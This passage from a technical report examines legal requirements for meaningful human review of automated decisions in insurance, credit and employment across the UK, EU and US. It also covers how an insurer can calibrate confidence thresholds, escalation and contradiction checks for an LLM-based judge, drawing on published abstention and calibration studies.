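The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with looser rules on automated decisions, in force since February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. If it also has a legal or similarly significant effect, the organisation must tell the person about it, let them give their side, and provide human intervention and a way to contest the result if they ask.

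Unlike the EU, the UK no longer generally prohibits such decisions. A British lender can refuse a loan automatically without showing that automation was necessary for the contract, provided it offers those safeguards. The UK still tightly limits fully automated decisions based on health data and other sensitive information, which require either explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a basis in law or a contract.

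The Act requires organisations judging whether human involvement was meaningful to consider how far they reached the decision through profiling, which means automated analysis of someone's personal characteristics or behaviour. It sets no minimum review time or list of documents to check. Under guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, reviewers should also weigh and interpret the recommendation, consider other relevant factors, and have the authority to go against it. An employee who applies each recommendation as a matter of routine does not meet that standard.

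An insurer can test whether human involvement is meaningful by taking a case the automated judge got wrong and checking whether the reviewer had the information, time and power to reach a different result. If any of these was missing, the involvement was probably not meaningful. Reviewers who have all three may still miss errors, and this report discusses the evidence on that later.

### Insurance denials in the United States

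The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, but it has some of the firmest rules on medical denials. Medicare Advantage plans, which are private, cover more than half of the people in Medicare. If a plan expects to deny all or part of a request on grounds of medical necessity, a physician or another appropriate health professional with expertise suited to the service must review the request before the plan issues its decision. The rule also applies, for example, when a doctor requests 20 days of rehabilitation and the plan expects to approve only 10.

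The decision must also be based on the individual patient's circumstances. CMS told plans in 2024 that they could use algorithms to assist, but that an algorithm would not comply if it relied on a larger data set instead of the patient's history, doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. A denial that software based on averages therefore remains noncompliant if a clinician signs it without looking at the record. If a patient appeals a denial made on medical grounds, a different physician must reconsider it.

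Several states have written similar rules for the insurers they regulate:

- California's law, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or other competent professional may make that determination, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history.
- Arizona has required a medical director to review each such denial individually since July 2026. The director must use independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.
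- Texas prohibits the use of an automated system to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly".

The Texas wording is the hardest to apply to an automated judge. If a clinician reads a draft refusal and the judge's supporting verdict, then signs, the judge may have partly made the determination. An insurer can reduce this risk by having the clinician write down a conclusion based on the record before seeing the verdict.

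The state laws also generally do not apply to health plans in which the employer pays workers' medical claims itself. These plans cover most Americans who get insurance through an employer. Federal rules for them require appeals to be decided by someone who was not involved in the first refusal, and that person must consult a health professional if the refusal involved medical judgment. The rules do not require a clinician to review the first refusal, so if a patient does not appeal, a clinician may never look at her case.

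Courts are now considering what counts as a review. In 2023 the ProPublica reporters Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong described a system at the insurer Cigna that compared treatments with a list of accepted diagnoses and sent mismatches to doctors to refuse. Over two months, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said that the system sped up payment for routine, inexpensive services and did not prevent anyone from getting care. In March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of a lawsuit by patients to proceed, an early ruling that did not establish that Cigna broke the law. But nobody can read a patient's history in 1.2 seconds, so a process like this would be very hard to defend under the California or Arizona rules.

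Congress has not set a general federal standard. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (May 2026) described Congress as still considering AI legislation. The Seniors Deserve SMARTER Care Act, introduced in 2025, would end Medicare's WISeR pilot. The Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act, also introduced in 2025, would make Medicare Advantage plans handle prior authorization electronically and report more about their decisions. Supporters would have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

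In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot repeal those laws by itself, so an insurer should keep following them unless a court or Congress intervenes.

### Reasons for refused credit

US credit law regulates how lenders explain a refusal but leaves the decision to them. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must normally notify the applicant within 30 days. The lender must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. Saying only that the applicant did not meet the required score or internal standards is not enough.

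No person has to examine the application, so a quick sign-off is not a concern. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender used, which is difficult to ensure with an automated judge. A language model can write a plausible explanation, for instance that the applicant's income was too low for the loan, even if something else in the file determined its verdict. The lender needs a way to test the explanation, such as changing the income in a copy of the file to see whether the verdict changes.

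EU law also requires an accurate explanation. A mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that giving her a complex formula would not be enough.

An applicant who learns that the lender misread her income can send in a payslip, but Regulation B does not require the lender to reopen the case.

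### Hiring and dismissal

The strictest employment rule covers platform work, such as driving or delivering for an app. Under an EU directive that member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, a human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, and any other decision that harms the worker equally. The directive does not cover ordinary employees, who still depend on Article 22 of the GDPR and, from December 2027, on the AI Act.

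In the US, most rules on AI in employment deal with discrimination and disclosure. New York City requires annual bias audits of certain automated hiring tools and notice to candidates. Illinois has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment since January 2026 and requires employers to tell workers about its use. An employer could comply with both laws and still let software make every rejection without human review.

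California's privacy regulations come closest to defining adequate human involvement. They apply to technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making about jobs, lending, housing, education or healthcare. Human involvement exempts a decision only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Otherwise the business must give notice and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. Companies already using such tools have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Much medical and financial data falls outside the rules because other privacy laws cover it.

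Litigation may eventually have more influence than these notices. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against him by race, age and disability when he applied for more than 100 jobs. One rejection allegedly arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In July 2024 a federal court in California held that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its software. In May 2025 it allowed the age claims to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Both rulings let the case go forward without deciding whether the software discriminated.

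In both the agency ruling and SCHUFA, the courts looked past the formal decision-maker to the company that supplied the assessment. But under US discrimination law, the central question is whether the result was unlawful, so an employer cannot defend a discriminatory rejection merely by showing that a manager approved it.

### Which cases always go to a person

Sending every adverse high-impact decision to a person before it takes effect is simpler than writing separate routing rules for each jurisdiction, which would be hard to maintain and easy to get wrong. A decision is adverse if it refuses, reduces, delays or ends something that someone has requested or already has. An organisation may route other decisions to either automatic acceptance or human review, as long as the law allows automation.

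This goes beyond the legal minimum in places, most obviously for credit in the US. Lenders might object that it slows down simple applications, and that a weak reviewer can make a good automated judge's results worse. These objections are worth testing on real cases where no law requires a person to decide, but where the law does, the organisation cannot drop the review and has to improve it instead.

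A verdict that looks favourable may still be adverse to someone. An arbitration award in one party's favour goes against the other, so a person should decide every award. Otherwise the parties risk annulment, as when the Quebec court annulled an award full of fabricated authorities. In safety decisions, a reassuring verdict may be dangerous. If an automated judge finds that a patient with chest pain needs no urgent care, a person should check that finding even though nobody has been refused anything.

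| Decision | What triggers the rule | What the person must do | Is a quick sign-off enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health insurance, US | Medicare Advantage: full or partial denial on medical grounds. California: also a delay or change | A qualified clinician considers the patient's own record before the decision | No |
| Credit, EU | A solely automated decision, including a score on which the lender draws strongly | Examine the relevant data and be able to change the result; where an exception applies, intervene on request | No |
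| Credit, US | A refusal | Nothing, but the lender must give specific, accurate reasons or offer them | No person required |
| Platform work, EU | Restriction, suspension or termination | Take the decision | No |
| Hiring, US | Use of certain tools, depending on the state or city | Usually nothing; in California, real involvement avoids the duties on automated decisions | In California, no |
| Courts and arbitration, EU | Use of a high-risk tool, from December 2027 | Oversee the tool and be able to override it; judges keep the final decision | No |
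| Safety, EU | A remote biometric match, from December 2027 | Two people confirm it separately, with some exceptions for police and borders | No |
| Any significant decision, UK | No meaningful human involvement | Intervene if the person asks; stricter limits apply to health data | No |

At the hypothetical insurer, every denial on medical grounds goes to a clinician. The refusal of the spinal scan is one of these, because it depends on whether the patient has had enough physiotherapy to justify the scan. Even if the judge is 99% confident that the draft refusal is correct, a clinician with suitable expertise has to read the referral letter and physiotherapy notes and be free to approve the scan. The insurer should treat partial approvals and delays to care the same way.

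At the refusal rates KFF found, that could mean up to 2,500 cases a month. Refusals on purely administrative grounds, such as a lapsed membership, also go to a person, but that person does not need medical training. The insurer should not relabel a medical question as an administrative one to save a clinician's time. For example, a clinician should review a refusal based on a patient not completing six weeks of physiotherapy, even though checking this may look like counting appointments. The clinician might see from the notes that she stopped after two weeks because the exercises made a nerve injury worse.

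The other requests, at least 7,500 a month, are draft approvals. Where the law permits automatic approval, the insurer can accept the judge's verdict on many of them without human review and send people those where the judge abstains, the evidence conflicts or a citation does not support the draft.

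## Abstentions: setting the point at which a case goes to a person

The automated judge will give no verdict on some of the hypothetical insurer's draft approvals, and a person will take over those cases. More often, the judge will give a verdict with some uncertainty. The insurer has to decide how much uncertainty it can tolerate and treat any verdict above that limit as an abstention.

### Chow's rule

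The standard method comes from C. K. Chow's work on machine recognition, published in 1970. Let $p$ be the chance that a verdict is right, $L$ the loss if the insurer accepts a wrong one, and $c$ the cost of having a person review the case. The insurer should accept the verdict when

$$(1-p)L \le c$$

The left side is the average loss from accepting verdicts of this kind, so the insurer pays for a review only when it costs less than that loss.

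Suppose a wrong approval costs $1,000, because the insurer pays for treatment the policy does not cover, and a review costs $20. The insurer can tolerate a 2% chance of error, which puts the threshold at 0.98. Accepting a verdict with a 99% chance of being right costs $10 on average, less than a review. At 95% it costs $50, so a person should review the case.

That calculation assumes that the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer errs in 2% of cases, and each error also costs $1,000, a review costs $20 plus an expected $20 in errors, so the threshold falls to 0.96.

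A less accurate reviewer lowers the threshold further. The reviewer in the earlier example corrected 60% of wrong verdicts and overturned 5% of right ones. The chance of a wrong decision after review is then $0.4(1-p) + 0.05p$, and with the same costs the threshold drops to about 0.89. The lower threshold does not apply where the law requires a person to decide.

Reviewers also make more mistakes on some kinds of case than on others. To account for this, *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) uses examples of an expert's decisions to train a system that chooses who should handle each case. If the insurer's clinicians are reliable on physiotherapy but often misread genetic tests, the insurer should use a separate reviewer error rate for each.

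Losses vary too, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a cost that can differ from case to case. If a wrong approval would put a patient through unnecessary surgery, the insurer might set the loss at $50,000. With a $20 review by a perfect reviewer, the threshold would be 0.9996. Few organisations could show that a judge was that reliable, so it is simpler to send all such cases to a person.

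The rule's weak point is $p$, because nobody knows the true chance that a particular verdict is right. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues found that the rule performs poorly when the estimates of $p$ are very inaccurate. But the insurer only needs to know which side of the threshold a case is on. With a threshold of 0.8, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, it makes no difference whether the true figure is 0.88 or 0.96.

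### Why the judge should not pick the cases itself

Models do not reliably abstain when the file is inadequate, so simply telling the judge to do so is not enough. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that had no good answer. Some rested on a false premise, and others lacked necessary information. For several mathematics and science tests, the researchers created such questions by deleting the context and keeping only the final question.

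Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the versions without it and often invented the missing details. A carefully written instruction helped but did not solve the problem.

Those models are now old, but newer ones have similar trouble. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that open reasoning models still tend to do worse on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested whether models would decline impossible or ambiguous instructions to a robot, and found that GPT-5.4 abstained less often at higher reasoning effort.

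A model that abstains often may also be declining questions it could answer. To tell useful abstentions from needless ones, *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tests eight Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT models on two versions of each multiple-choice question, both with an option to abstain. One version includes the right answer, and the other replaces it with another wrong answer, so abstaining is the only correct response. A model that abstains equally often on both versions is not reacting to the missing answer.

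Training a model to abstain can simply make it decline more questions. In *DeclineCraft* (2026), one model trained this way answered 22.7% of answerable questions correctly, compared with 49.1% for the version without that training. Much of the drop came from questions that it declined but other models answered correctly. On the questions it attempted, it was about as accurate as the version without the training.

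Most of these tests use short questions, so a judge with a full case file may do better. The insurer can check by removing the physiotherapy notes from files in which the decision depends on them, and counting how often the judge still gives a verdict.

### Where the confidence figure comes from

Since the judge's own abstentions are unreliable, the insurer also needs a confidence score for each verdict. There are several ways to get one:

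- Label probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. If the verdict is "supported" or "unsupported", the software can read off the probability of the chosen label.
- Stated confidence. The judge writes down a figure, as the Mayo Clinic's judge does with its high, medium or low.
- Repeated runs. The software asks for the same verdict several times and measures how often the answers agree.
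- Simulated annotators. The software shows the judge a few decisions by one human annotator and asks for a verdict, does the same with examples from other annotators, and averages the resulting probabilities. Confidence is low if the simulated people disagree.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, introduced the last method and compared it with two of the others. GPT-4-turbo had to choose the better of two chatbot answers, and the researchers checked its choices against people's:

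| Source of confidence | Average gap between confidence and actual agreement | Chance that a right verdict outranks a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Label probability | 0.217 | 0.642 |
| Stated confidence | 0.215 | 0.550 |
| Simulated annotators | 0.095 | 0.723 |

The last column matters most for routing. It gives the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. GPT-4-turbo's stated confidence scored barely above 0.5.

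The ranking may be different for current models. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) compared up to 18 models on three benchmarks and found that stated confidence is now the better signal on leading commercial models released since 2025. Label probabilities have also become harder to use. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that many commercial models do not supply them, and that the probabilities bunch above 0.999 when a judge must answer in a fixed data format. Three Qwen3.5 judges tended to be more confident when they were wrong.

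Repeated runs measure consistency, but a judge can make the same mistake every time. Rewording the instructions is a harder test. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a judge called JEV never changed its verdict across 96 repeat requests, but it changed four of 48 verdicts when the researchers paraphrased the rubric.

### How to calibrate a threshold

A score of 0.98 from the judge may not mean a 98% chance of being right, whatever the source of the score. The insurer can avoid relying on the scale by testing the threshold on cases with known answers. It first sets a limit, such as 5%, on selective error, which is the share of accepted verdicts that are wrong.

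Clinicians then decide a random sample of past draft approvals without seeing the judge's verdicts. The insurer runs the judge on the same cases and counts how many verdicts it would accept at a proposed threshold, $m$, and how many of those are wrong, $w$. If 4 of 200 accepted verdicts are wrong, the observed error is 2%. The true rate may be higher than the sample shows, so the insurer needs an upper limit on it.

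The Clopper–Pearson bound provides one. It is the error rate $R$ at which the chance of seeing $w$ or fewer errors is exactly 5%:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{w}\binom{m}{k}R^k(1-R)^{m-k}=0.05$$

With 4 errors in 200 cases, the upper bound on the error rate is about 4.5%, so the threshold meets the 5% limit at 95% confidence. With 2 errors in 100, the observed rate is also 2%, but the bound is about 6.2%, so the threshold fails. If the true rate were 5%, a sample of 100 would contain two or fewer errors about 12% of the time, which is too often to rule out luck. A sample of 200 would contain four or fewer only about 2.6% of the time.

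Even if the automated judge makes no errors, the insurer must check at least 59 accepted verdicts to show that the error rate is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%. In the surgery example, showing that the rate is below 0.04% would take almost 7,500 accepted verdicts without an error.

To choose among several thresholds, the insurer can test the strictest first, such as 0.999, and then move to lower ones in order. It stops at the first threshold whose bound exceeds the limit and uses the previous one. Jung and colleagues use this procedure, called fixed-sequence testing.

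Some organisations may want to accept two kinds of verdict, each with its own threshold. MAPIE's *Risk Control for LLM as a Judge with Abstention*, a worked example for an open-source library, does this for a judge that decides whether an answer contains invented information. The example uses simulated scores. When thresholds were chosen on raw results, the judge never abstained, and 80.6% of its "invented" verdicts were right on new data, barely above the 80% target. When thresholds were chosen with a statistical margin, the judge abstained on about 8% of cases, and that figure rose to 87.3%.

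### What the guarantee leaves out

A 5% limit applies to the average across accepted verdicts, so individual cases can be much riskier. Suppose the insurer accepts 90 verdicts that each have a 1% chance of being wrong and 10 that each have a 40% chance. The average chance of error is 4.9%, which meets the limit. Under Chow's rule, with the costs used earlier, a person would review those 10, because accepting one costs $400 on average, while a review costs $20.

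The overall error rate can also be low when the rate for one subgroup is high. If 20 of the 200 accepted verdicts concern spinal scans and three of the four errors are among them, the error rate is 15% for spinal scans and about 0.6% for everything else. To show that each of ten treatment types meets the 5% limit, the insurer would need at least 59 accepted cases of each type, even if it found no errors.

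The guarantee also assumes that future cases resemble the sample. They may not if the policy changes, the vendor updates the model, or clinics learn which phrases get a request approved. The insurer has to calibrate again after any of these changes.

The 95% applies to a threshold the insurer fixed in advance. If the insurer tries 20 thresholds that are all too lenient, each may have up to a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the results were independent, at least one could pass 64% of the time. In practice, the thresholds accept mostly the same cases, so the risk is smaller, but it can still be well above 5%. Fixed-sequence testing avoids this problem by testing thresholds in a preset order and stopping at the first failure.

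### Looking for evidence before asking a person

Sometimes the judge abstains only because it lacks a document. If the physiotherapy notes are unreadable, the insurer can ask the clinic for a better copy before sending the case to a clinician. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tested this idea on general knowledge questions, using web search to find the missing information.

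Their judge sees a question and another model's answer, and decides whether the answer is true or false. The process then has three steps:

1. The judge decides from its own knowledge. The software calculates its uncertainty from the probabilities of "True" and "False", and accepts the verdict if the uncertainty is below a first threshold.
2. Otherwise the software searches the web, adds the top three results to the file, and asks the judge again. It accepts the new verdict if the uncertainty is below a second threshold.
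3. If the judge is still too uncertain, it abstains and the software marks the case for human review.

The researchers used Clopper–Pearson bounds to calibrate the two thresholds jointly, because the error that matters is the error among all accepted verdicts, whichever step they come from. They tested four small open judges on two models' answers to 2,000 questions from each of four benchmarks. For each combination, they randomly split the questions in half 100 times, each time setting the thresholds on one half and measuring the results on the other.

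The average error stayed at or below the limit in all 32 combinations, and web search increased coverage, the share of verdicts the software could accept. With a 20% error limit, one judge's coverage on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, rose from 7% to 82%. The gain came from the new evidence, because on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, asking the same judge to check its own verdict raised coverage only from 5% to 7%, while searching raised it to 74%.

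An error limit of 20% would be far too loose for medical approvals. At a 5% limit, coverage was at most 21% on every benchmark, and on Natural Questions it was between 0% and 1%. The models tested were small, and a stronger judge would probably do better. But the guarantee limits errors only among accepted verdicts, so a weak judge can meet it by accepting almost nothing.

The researchers' search for thresholds also weakens the formal guarantee. They tried every pair of uncertainty values in the calibration half, which could be up to a million pairs, and kept the pair with the highest coverage. When they corrected for this search, coverage on Natural Questions fell from 82% to 5%. Badshah and colleagues call the correction very loose because neighbouring thresholds accept nearly the same cases. The uncorrected thresholds did keep errors within the limit on the test questions. An organisation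 that wants the formal guarantee without losing so much coverage can test a short list of thresholds fixed in advance.

About three months later, the researchers repeated the searches for two benchmarks. More than half of the top results were different, but the old thresholds still kept errors within the limit.

Adding evidence made the judge less certain on 14–29% of questions, often because the search results were only partly relevant or contradicted one another. The second threshold sends many of these cases to abstention. It cannot catch cases where the judge is confident despite mixed evidence, which are covered in the section on contradictions.

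The guarantee also depends on how wrong verdicts are identified. In this study, another model compared each answer with a reference answer. When the researchers required an exact match instead, one judge's coverage on Natural Questions at a 15% limit fell from 56% to zero, because correct answers worded differently counted as wrong. The insurer would face a similar problem if its clinicians disagreed about which approvals were sound. The researchers did not carry out the human review in the last step, so we don't know whether people would have done better on the remaining cases.

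### Escalating to a stronger model

*Trust or Escalate* uses abstention mainly to save money. A cheap model judges each case first. If its confidence is too low, the case goes to a better model and then, if necessary, to the best one available. Each model has its own calibrated confidence threshold, and the system abstains if even the last model falls below its threshold.

The experiments show why the statistical margin is worth having. The researchers wanted verdicts on pairs of summaries to match the human majority at least 90% of the time, and repeated the test on 1,000 random splits of the data:

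| Method | Coverage | Runs that reached 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Accept GPT-4-turbo when its label probability is at least 0.9 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| Choose the threshold that just reached 90% on the calibration sample, GPT-4-turbo only | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Use three models, with thresholds chosen by an upper bound | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The bound lowered coverage by only two points compared with the simpler calibration, and it raised the success rate from about half to the 90% target. But the system gave no verdict on 44% of the pairs. In a separate test with chatbot answers, people also disagreed more about the cases on which the system abstained. On average, 81.5% of annotators chose the majority answer in those cases, against 90.2% in the accepted ones. That is encouraging, because a person's judgment matters most when people disagree.

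The method also reached its target in more than 90% of runs when it was calibrated on answers from one group of chatbots and tested on answers from another, though it lost some coverage.

Li and colleagues tested a simpler arrangement with more recent models. JEV, a commercial service, returns a verdict and a probability for each label but no written reasons. It costs about 4 cents per 1,000 judgments, compared with about $12 for GPT-6. The software accepts JEV's verdict when the highest of JEV's label probabilities reaches a threshold, and otherwise uses GPT-6's verdict.

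With a threshold of 0.9, the pair chose the better of two answers in 93.4% of 1,610 cases, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the price. GPT-6 judged only 31% of the cases. The researchers then ran a live test on two new sets of harder questions, choosing each threshold from 100 labelled cases. These thresholds were much stricter, at 0.95 and 0.99, and 74% of cases went to GPT-6. Accuracy matched GPT-6's, at 90.2%, but the saving fell to a quarter.

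How the researchers used the labelled cases mattered more than how many they had. The researchers required the combined system to be at most two percentage points less accurate than GPT-6. Thresholds chosen because they met this standard on the labelled sample failed to meet it on other cases 40–50% of the time. Thresholds chosen with a statistical margin and about 100 labels failed about 5% of the time.

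JEV's confidence predicted its errors less well when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one. Similarly, in the Polish exam, GPT-4o gave high marks to well-written but legally unsound judgments. On general responses with no reference text to check against, JEV's average confidence was 0.91, but it agreed with the human labels only 53.5% of the time. Its confidence there did not separate right verdicts from wrong ones at all, so no threshold could have picked out the cases it got wrong.

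Neither system sends a case to a person. *Trust or Escalate* stops after its strongest model, and in the JEV arrangement GPT-6 always makes the final decision. The JEV arrangement matched GPT-6 on the live test but was still wrong in almost 10% of cases, and GPT-6 cannot correct an error that it shares with JEV. Li and colleagues leave a final human review to future work and warn against leaving consequential decisions to any automated judge alone. The insurer could use a stronger model as a middle step, as long as cases that remain doubtful go to a person and the calibration also includes the stronger model's errors.

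### The same threshold in eight set-ups

The point at which cases go to a person also depends on technical choices that may look minor. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to the UK prime minister into 21 policy topics and compared the results with human coders' labels. Yorke used eight set-ups of the model. For instance, some gave it examples or the historical period, and others asked it to reason before answering.

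Accuracy was almost the same in all eight, between 68.2% and 70.3%. Yorke then applied the same rule to each, sending a case to review if its confidence score was below 0.99. The share sent to review ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. For the insurer's 7,500 draft approvals, that would mean between about 70 and more than 3,000 reviews a month.

| Set-up | Sent to review | Accuracy of all labels | Accuracy of accepted labels |
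|---|---|---|---|
| Default, with examples | 36.0% | 69.6% | 83.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 0.9% | 68.5% | 68.7% |

In the default set-up, the rule found many of the errors. With step-by-step reasoning it found hardly any, because almost every score was close to 1, even for labels that disagreed with the human coders. This is good evidence that an organisation can have a review rule that appears to work but finds almost no errors. It is only weak evidence that reasoning causes overconfidence, because part of the cause may be that the software read the probability of a topic code mentioned in the reasoning instead of the one in the final answer.

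Agreement between the set-ups was not a safe substitute. All eight gave the same label to 908 of the 1,199 questions for which Yorke had complete results. If an organisation had accepted those labels and sent the other questions to people, coverage would have been 76%, but 191 of the accepted labels (21%) would have differed from the human coding. Some of those 191 may be defensible. For example, a question about a women's refuge in financial trouble can reasonably count as either crime or social welfare.

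Even with the set-up unchanged, 65 of the 1,200 questions received a different label at least once when Yorke ran the default version five times. Yorke tested GPT-4o, an old model, on a single task, so the figures will differ elsewhere. Yorke also examined 37 UK and EU policy documents and found that they expect testing and human oversight but leave many choices about measures and thresholds to organisations. The insurer therefore can't take a suitable number from the rules.

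### Checks to run before trusting a threshold

1. Fix the whole set-up first, including the model version, the instructions, the output format and the way the software reads the confidence score. A threshold calibrated for one set-up should not carry over to another. Keep the raw outputs as well: Yorke ran 17 set-ups but could analyse only eight, because someone had deleted the cloud environment that held the raw results.

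2. Look at the spread of scores. If nearly all are above 0.99, a threshold of 0.98 will send almost nothing to review, however many errors there are.

3. Compare the error rate among accepted verdicts with the rate among all verdicts. If the two are nearly equal, the score isn't finding the errors, and the insurer needs another source of confidence or a person on every case.

4. Use a random sample of the cases to which the threshold will apply. Draft approvals are the right sample for the insurer, because refusals go to a clinician anyway. The people who supply the right answers should not see the judge's verdicts, or they may simply follow them.

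5. Choose the threshold with an upper bound, starting from the strictest, and then test it on a second sample that played no part in the choice.

6. Break down the accepted errors by treatment, patient group and size of loss. Ten wrong approvals of a $40 blood test may matter less than one of an operation. Where a group is too small to test, send its cases to a person.

7. Remove a vital document from some files and plant a known fault in others. A judge that stays confident in either situation needs more than a new threshold.

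8. After launch, have people review a random sample of the verdicts the system accepts, because nobody would otherwise see its confident mistakes. If the insurer checks 200 a month and finds four errors each time, after three months it has 12 errors in 600, and the upper bound falls from about 4.5% to about 3.2%. If errors start to rise, it should send more cases to people while it finds out why.

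## Contradictions: finding them and stopping a one-sided verdict

A confidence threshold sends a case to a person when the judge is unsure. It does not help when two clinicians have written opposite things in a file and the judge confidently follows one of them. The insurer therefore needs separate tests for four kinds of contradiction:

- Sources conflict. For each condition in the policy, a model looks for one passage that supports it and one that counts against it. If the model can quote both, and the difference could change the outcome, the sources conflict.
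- A verdict conflicts with evidence the judge itself listed. The judge lists the passages for and against before it gives a verdict, and software compares the two. A one-sided verdict fails if the list has a material passage on the other side.
- A judge changes its verdict. The software runs the same case again, then once more with the documents in reverse order.
- Judges disagree. Two judges assess the case separately, and the software compares their verdicts before any vote or average.

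The record should show which test a case failed. Sources in a patient's file can conflict however good the judge is, but a verdict that changes with the order of the documents is a fault in the judge. If that happens often, the insurer has to fix or replace the judge.

### Conflicting evidence and missing evidence

Better retrieval can supply missing evidence, but it cannot repair a one-sided verdict when the judge already had both sides in front of it (Xu, 2026, *Cherry-pick Override*). For example, an insurer can ask for missing physiotherapy notes. But if the file already contains a letter describing a full six-week course and an attendance log listing two sessions, another search will find the same two documents. A further document might show which side is right, but someone still has to weigh it.

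A single uncertainty score can hide this difference. Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EVIDENTIALRAG*, describe a question-answering system that measures conflict and ignorance separately. A small model reads each document and gives every possible answer $j$ an evidence score $e_j$. With $M$ possible answers, the system turns the scores into a belief in each answer, $b_j$, and a remainder, $u$, that stands for ignorance:

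$$b_j = \frac{e_j}{\sum_i e_i + M} \qquad u = \frac{M}{\sum_i e_i + M}$$

Suppose the possible answers are "completed" and "not completed". The letter scores 8 for "completed" and the log scores 8 for "not completed". Each score gives a belief of 0.8 in that answer and an ignorance of 0.2. The conflict between the documents is the product of the opposing beliefs, 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. If both documents were unreadable, every score would be zero, ignorance would be 1 and conflict would be zero.

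The system then combines the documents. A standard method, Dempster's rule, discards the conflict and rescales what is left, which would give the letter and the log a combined uncertainty of only 0.11. Hossain and colleagues instead add 60% of the conflict to the uncertainty, which gives 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.64, or about 0.42. Their system answers directly when uncertainty is below 0.35, describes the disagreement when it is between 0.35 and 0.65, and abstains when it is higher.

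The combined figure still mixes ignorance with conflict. Two vague notes that both weakly suggest the patient finished the course, with a score of 1 each, produce an uncertainty of 0.44 and no conflict, yet the system would treat them much like the letter and the log. Hossain and colleagues calculate the average conflict as a diagnostic but do not use it to route cases. The insurer should use both numbers, requesting documents when ignorance is high and sending the case to a clinician when conflict is high.

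On questions with unreliable or contradictory search results, 34.8% of the system's answers contained an unsupported or contradicted claim, compared with 45.3% for the best of three other systems. It was about as accurate as that system on ordinary questions. It handled 51.2% of real conflicts properly, up from 35.2%, but still mishandled almost half. The method also treats all sources as equally reliable, so a physiotherapist's own record counts no more than a second-hand remark in a letter.

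### How often medical sources differ

*Same Question, Different Source, Different Answer* (Li, Padman and Krishnan, 2026) audited the advice that US transplant centres give patients. It used 102 handbooks from 23 centres and 1,115 questions, most of them from patient forums and medical organisations' question pages. A language model answered each question separately from every relevant handbook, then compared the answers in pairs.

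In 78.9% of the 5.7 million pairs, at least one handbook did not address the question. Among the other 1.2 million, 75.4% gave compatible answers with different details, 12.9% differed in a way that mattered clinically, and 7.1% gave the same advice. Fewer than 0.1% gave directly opposite advice. In a typical difference, one centre allowed exercise six weeks after a transplant and another after eight to twelve.

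At least two handbooks gave clinically different answers to 55.6% of the questions relevant to every transplant patient. For questions about a particular organ, the share ranged from 29.9% for the pancreas to 54.2% for the lung.

A test that looks only for direct opposites would miss nearly all of these differences. The insurer's test has to check whether a different date, dose or number of sessions would change the decision. Better retrieval can also reveal conflicts. With a larger model and stronger search than in an earlier run, the share of handbooks with no answer fell by about 14 percentage points, and the share of questions with a meaningful difference rose by about 16 points.

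The 12.9% figure is approximate. Two people labelled a sample of 200 pairs and agreed on 146, and the model matched 87.7% of those labels. Most of its errors involved answers that the people considered compatible but different in detail. The audit also compared handbooks from different hospitals, not notes about one patient, so an insurer can't learn from it how often its own files conflict.

The right next step depends on why the sources differ. *From Evidence to Judgment* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) sorts each set of documents into one of five types from earlier research: no conflict, complementary information, conflicting opinions, outdated information and misinformation. At the insurer, software could combine one note about pain with another about mobility, or replace a test result with its corrected version. A clinician needs to weigh the reasons when two surgeons disagree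 about whether a scan is necessary, and to review any record that may be false.

Instructions alone may not get a model to do this sorting reliably. Mishra and colleagues prompted three small models to take notes on each document before answering. None refused any of the 128 questions that the documents could not answer. Models that the researchers trained to label each document and name the type of conflict before responding were much better at deciding when to refuse.

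### One-sided verdicts on two-sided evidence

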